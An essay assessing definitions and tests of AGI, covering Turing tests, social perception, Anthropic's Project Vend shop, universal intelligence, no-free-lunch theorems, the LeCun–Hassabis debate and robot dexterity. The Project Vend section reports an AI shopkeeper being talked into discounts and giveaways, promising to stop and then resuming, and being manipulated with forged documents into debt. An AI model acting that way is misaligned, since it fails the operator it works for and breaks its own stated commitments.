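Chen and colleagues' evidence for AGI included a Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With a more basic prompt, the judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so some judges were fairly easy to fool.

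The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could make convincing small talk with a stranger. This takes some social skill, because a player has to match the other person's tone, avoid sounding too knowledgeable and tell when a question is a trap. But the researchers chose the character and supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out how to appear human.

Five minutes is also too short to test most of what people need social competence for. A foreman might make a good first impression on a crew and lose their respect within a week. Nobody in the conversation had to apologize, refuse a friend a favour or keep a secret for a month. The judges wanted only to identify the machine, and their opinion of it afterwards didn't matter to either side.

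### Social scenes on video

Typed conversations leave out the faces, voices and gestures that Thorndike considered essential. In *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* (2025), Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues tested whether more than 350 AI models could understand silent three-second video clips. Human viewers rated features such as whether two people in a clip were facing each other or communicating. The viewers mostly agreed with one another, but no model predicted all of their ratings well.

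Language models that worked from written descriptions of the clips predicted people's ratings better than video models that worked from the clips themselves, partly because the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out what mattered in each scene. The study is too old to show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Watching a three-second clip is also much easier than taking part in a social situation. A teacher explaining fractions, for example, also has to notice that two pupils at the back have stopped speaking to each other and decide whether to step in.

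### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, helped set it up. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees.

The employees soon found that they could talk Claudius into discounts. It gave out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave away some goods, including a cube of tungsten. When somebody asked why it offered Anthropic employees 25% off when nearly all its customers worked there, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and said it would drop the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, and the shop lost money.

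Claudius could explain the problem once somebody pointed it out, so its main failure was in how it acted. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to do what people asked. If so, the failure was partly a tendency to comply rather than an inability to refuse. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish tendencies from abilities, though the difference hardly matters to a shop owner whose assistant never refuses customers.

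In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and reported to another AI agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop largely stopped losing money. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited the improvement more to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising anything, than to Seymour Cash.

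Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in their own office. They persuaded it to give its stock away, partly by showing it forged documents from a board meeting, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Human shop assistants also make mistakes, and most don't have customers who spend the day trying to trick them. Employers give them rules about discounts for much the same reason that Anthropic gave Claudius procedures. No person ran the shop under the same conditions, so Project Vend can't show exactly how far Claudius fell short of a human. Still, most people would learn from being fooled a few times, and would probably notice that the office staff were laughing at them. Project Vend used 2025 models, and a repeat with current ones could turn out quite differently.

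### Social skill in two AGI frameworks

Claudius's weakness would hardly affect the AGI score, in which theory of mind is worth 2 points out of 100. *A Definition of AGI* illustrates the skill with the story of Mary and the mouldy crisps, but includes only the easiest of the three SimpleToM questions, whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 earned both points, although it answered only 64.4% of SimpleToM's behaviour questions and 40.0% of its judgement questions correctly.

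The framework spreads other interpersonal skills across its ten abilities. Working out how others feel, for example, falls under common sense, which is reasonable because understanding people depends on general knowledge and reasoning. But nothing in the framework requires a system to negotiate, settle a quarrel or refuse a persistent customer, so a system could score 100% and still run a shop as badly as Claudius did.

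Social skill counts for more in DeepMind's framework, where social cognition is one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues define it as both interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

As Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, though, good tests of social cognition are scarce. Many of the better tests of mental abilities are also public, so models may have trained on them. Secret questions would solve that problem for theory of mind. Social skills are harder to test because the test-taker needs a partner. A program can treat every test-taker the same way, but it may ignore charm, as the one in the persuasion game did. People respond more naturally, but no two respond alike, so testers need many conversations for a reliable score. For comparison, they would also need a large sample of people to negotiate under the same conditions as the AI system.

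### Leading, consoling and being trusted

Even a very good test of social skills might leave out roles that depend on other people. Nobody can lead without followers or console a person who refuses to be consoled. It is therefore unclear whether leading and consoling are abilities or roles that other people grant.

If a crew refused to work for an AI foreman, the refusal alone wouldn't show that the system lacked the ability to lead. A crew might refuse to work for a human foreman because of her accent, even though she is able to lead. It might also refuse because she broke her promises in her last job, which is evidence of how well she would lead. A crew could have either kind of reason for refusing to follow an AI.

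Leadership is a difficult case because winning people over is part of the job. A foreman who gives excellent orders that nobody follows isn't a good foreman. A nurse who is good at consoling people can often comfort even a patient who wants to be left alone. The experiments with labelled replies suggest that prejudice against machines would make both tasks harder for an AI system, but people also have to overcome prejudice at work.

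Being trusted is different from being trustworthy. A trustworthy person keeps promises, admits mistakes and doesn't take advantage of anyone, and testers can check all of this if they watch for long enough. Being trusted depends on what other people think, and they may be wrong. Thorndike listed the confidence man alongside the parish priest because both are good at managing people. If a definition of AGI required a system to be trusted without also requiring it to be trustworthy, a system skilled at fraud could meet it.

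People also have reasons other than skill to trust someone. A foreman who sends workers into an unsafe trench can lose his job and perhaps go to prison. The workers know this, so they have some assurance that he will be careful. An AI system has no job or freedom to lose, although a court could still punish the company that runs it. A crew could therefore reasonably prefer a human foreman to an AI system with the same skills.

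Accountability of this kind comes from laws and institutions, as an architect's licence does, so it isn't an ability. The expert-in-every-field definition also has to separate abilities from official positions. An AI system might write better rulings than any judge, but it wouldn't be a judge until a state appointed it. If "every field" includes holding such positions, parliaments could prevent AGI by refusing to appoint machines. The definition makes more sense if it requires only the skills that the positions call for, including earning people's trust. To test that skill fairly, researchers could put an AI foreman in charge of a wary crew for several months and compare it with human foremen whose crews were equally wary at the start.

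## Whether the human range of abilities is general

Nearly every definition of AGI measures generality against people, as if the human range of abilities were more or less complete. People are far worse than bats at navigating by echolocation, and the best human chess players lose to cheap software. If human abilities are only a small part of what a mind could do, an AI that matched all of them might still be rather specialized.

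### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, later helped to write a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed many existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a chess program. They turned this into a formula:

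Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

- *π* is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a job. It sends the agent observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
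- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum over all environments.

Suppose there are only two environments. The first, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's, has two keys and rewards the agent for pressing a different key from last time. The first reward available is 1/2, the next is 1/4, and so on. The second environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. A learner that misses the first reward and then works out the pattern gets 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. A program that can only play chess gets no reward in the first environment.

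| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating keys | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.063** | **0.001** |

The learner scores about 64 times as high, although it plays chess badly. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

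They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct, so it rewards a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

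Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require knowing the shortest program for each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which ones. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness developed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

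The score also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the keys 10. The chess program would then win, 0.125 to 0.013. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the ranking, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent machines if the language is simple.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score on this measure, above any person. Legg and Hutter call the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might also score higher than people.

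### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learners. Suppose a forager has four mushrooms, knows which of the first three are poisonous, and has to guess about the fourth. There are 16 ways to label four mushrooms as poisonous or safe. Whatever the first three are, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit, one with the fourth mushroom poisonous and one with it safe. If all 16 are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time, even one that goes against all past experience.

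Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) that every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) says that people often cite such theorems to argue that no algorithm can be general-purpose.

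The argument fails because the average counts every possible problem equally, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn. For example, at most about one in a million long strings of 0s and 1s has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the string. Nobody could learn anything in a world made of patternless strings, but in a real forest, mushrooms of the same species resemble each other, so experience helps.

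Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data from very different fields share a preference for simple patterns. They converted tables of data, including one on airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still learned from them. A learner can therefore be useful well outside the field it was designed for.

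The theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything. Every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. This is a serious objection to requiring success on every conceivable task, but a much weaker one to requiring success in every human field, since law, medicine and plumbing all belong to the same structured world.

### Yann LeCun and specialized humans

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that even people aren't general. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He called human generality an illusion and said that people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

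LeCun and three co-authors develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general: an ordinary adult can do many kinds of thing, such as walking, planning and recognizing objects, and people can train for any job. They consider both reasons circular, because people are judging their own generality against a list of tasks they chose themselves. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess has been much easier than walking for computers. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

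Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, a measure close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency.

This proposal keeps much of what Goldfeder and colleagues criticize. "Any task humans can do" still covers the human range, and adding useful tasks beyond it makes the list even longer. They don't define "useful", so testers would still have to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject some definitions because no system with limited resources could be strong at everything, but a system would need a lot of resources to learn to beat people at anything they can do.

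Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger case for specialized systems. AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein structures because its designers concentrated on that one problem. Training a model on several tasks at once can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also make the model worse at each of them. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that the best AI for predicting protein structures will also be the best at folding laundry. On the other hand, Goldblum and colleagues point out that one type of neural network, the transformer, now does many jobs that once needed specially designed programs. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that designers need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but argue that a protein-folding system still benefits from concentrating on proteins. They add that some broad models send different queries to different specialized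 parts of the network.

### Demis Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but he called brains "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything that a computer can compute. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any computation.

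This standard is too easy to meet, because an ordinary home computer with unlimited time and memory could also run any program, including any learning program. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied his idea of universal computation to intelligence. A universal machine can imitate any other machine but may do so far more slowly, and Easwaran suggested this could make it much less intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that with real limits on memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

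Hassabis's other argument is better. He finds it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. The examples are somewhat biased, though, because people tend to invent games and machines that people can use.

Much of the dispute disappears once "general" has a definite meaning:

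| Meaning of "general" | Are people general? |
|---|---|
| Performing well across all computable environments | To an unknown degree, and far from perfectly |
| Able to learn anything computable with unlimited time, memory and data | Perhaps, but so is a home computer with the right program |
| Able to reach a high level at any task within real limits | No |
| Able to learn a very wide range of tasks, including many new ones | Yes |

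LeCun and Hassabis could probably agree on all four answers, so their disagreement about whether people are general is mostly about what the word means. The fourth meaning is closest to ordinary usage. For example, people call a hospital "general" even though it doesn't treat animals.

Goldfeder and colleagues expected this objection and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. They reasonably warn that researchers who equate generality with humanity may set out merely to copy people. They also have a substantive disagreement with Hassabis about whether to aim for one broad system or many specialized ones, which experiments can help to settle. The two sides were closer on the state of the technology. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Hassabis's view that AI was still "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while LeCun was also sceptical of large language models.

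An AI that matched people at everything they do would therefore be general in the ordinary sense, even if better minds are possible. But "everything they do" includes many physical tasks.

### Bodily skill and the word "cognitive"

Nurses, cooks, electricians, dentists and hairdressers all need bodily skill. *A Definition of AGI* leaves it out to measure only the mind. In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues include motor control, the ability to move a body or a robot, as one way of generating actions. They leave out the details of touch, smell and temperature because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligence, though they note that the senses could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing.

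Chen and colleagues, who argue that AGI is already here, think general intelligence does not require a body or the ability to move. In a passage that Will Conner quotes on Daily Nous, they imagine an alien who communicates only by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. They say people would call both intelligent and would be deeply impressed by something that could answer any question without ever moving. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

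Conner replies that the alien and the brain show only that something without a working body could be *intelligent*, which may not be enough for *general* intelligence. He also points out that Hawking did have a body and acted on his own initiative, with the help of technology. The Hawking example shows that losing the ability to move needn't reduce someone's understanding, but there were still human tasks he couldn't do, such as repairing a boiler with his own hands.

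Daniel Story, who objected that Chen and colleagues shift their definition when a task needs a body, counts motor control among humans' core cognitive abilities. If he is right, the radio alien might be brilliant and still not meet Chen and colleagues' definition, which uses humans as the standard. They could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, but then their argument depends on what "cognitive" means.

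The cognitive part of a surgeon's work is hard to separate from the manual part. Reading a scan, deciding whether to operate and explaining the risks are all cognitive tasks. Tying off a bleeding vessel takes trained hands, but it also takes perception and judgement, because the surgeon has to notice how the tissue is responding and adjust within a second or two. Likewise, in plumbing, working out why a heating system keeps losing pressure is mostly reasoning, while loosening a rusted nut without cracking the pipe depends on feeling when to stop.

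Burnell and colleagues separate the ability to carry out an action from the ability to decide which action to take. One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether an expert could guide an untrained person through a job by phone. A plumber could talk a homeowner through letting the air out of a radiator, so the plumber's contribution to that job is almost entirely cognitive. No surgeon could talk a stranger through removing an appendix, because the surgeon can't pass on the bodily skill it requires, even though much of that skill happens in the brain.

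Whether a task requires a body also depends on who does it. Burnell and colleagues note that people have to move to produce text, by writing or typing, whereas an AI system can produce it directly. If a definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, it makes more sense to exclude only those whose result requires physical movement, such as mending a pipe, than to exclude everything people do by moving, which would include writing a letter.

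Definitions limited to cognitive tasks are reasonable if they state that limit clearly. An AI system could meet one by knowing everything a surgeon knows and giving excellent advice during operations, without being able to operate. The expert-in-every-field definition has no such limit, because surgery and plumbing are fields and their experts work with their hands. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that Hassabis's definition of AGI, which covers "cognitive" tasks, seems to leave out walking.

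### What robots could do in late 2026

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that converts camera images and instructions into robot movements. Daws (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* that the model helps robots handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects.

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot called Apollo 2, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them in the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or the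 speed of the work. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake about two-thirds of the time.

Other tasks show fast but uneven progress. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives these success rates:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
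| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Most adults could do all three almost every time. In July, the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google DeepMind (2026) said then that it was still working towards human-level dexterity.

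General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent, but the results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Newer models were much better at turning visual and other sensor data into suitable actions, but they still couldn't control a humanoid robot without such a controller. Some of the physical skill shown in a successful test may therefore come from the controller.

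Language models are much better at the coding part of robotics. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On every task that a human team had previously completed, Opus 4.7 was at least ten times as fast.

Robots usually learn manual skills from demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. A roboticist told Scientific American that this had worked much better than expected. Robots with no sense of force had learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter using vision alone. The method suits jobs that stay the same, such as sorting brackets, better than a plumber's job, where the pipes are different in every house. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test closer to the plumber's job, in which a robot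 must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.
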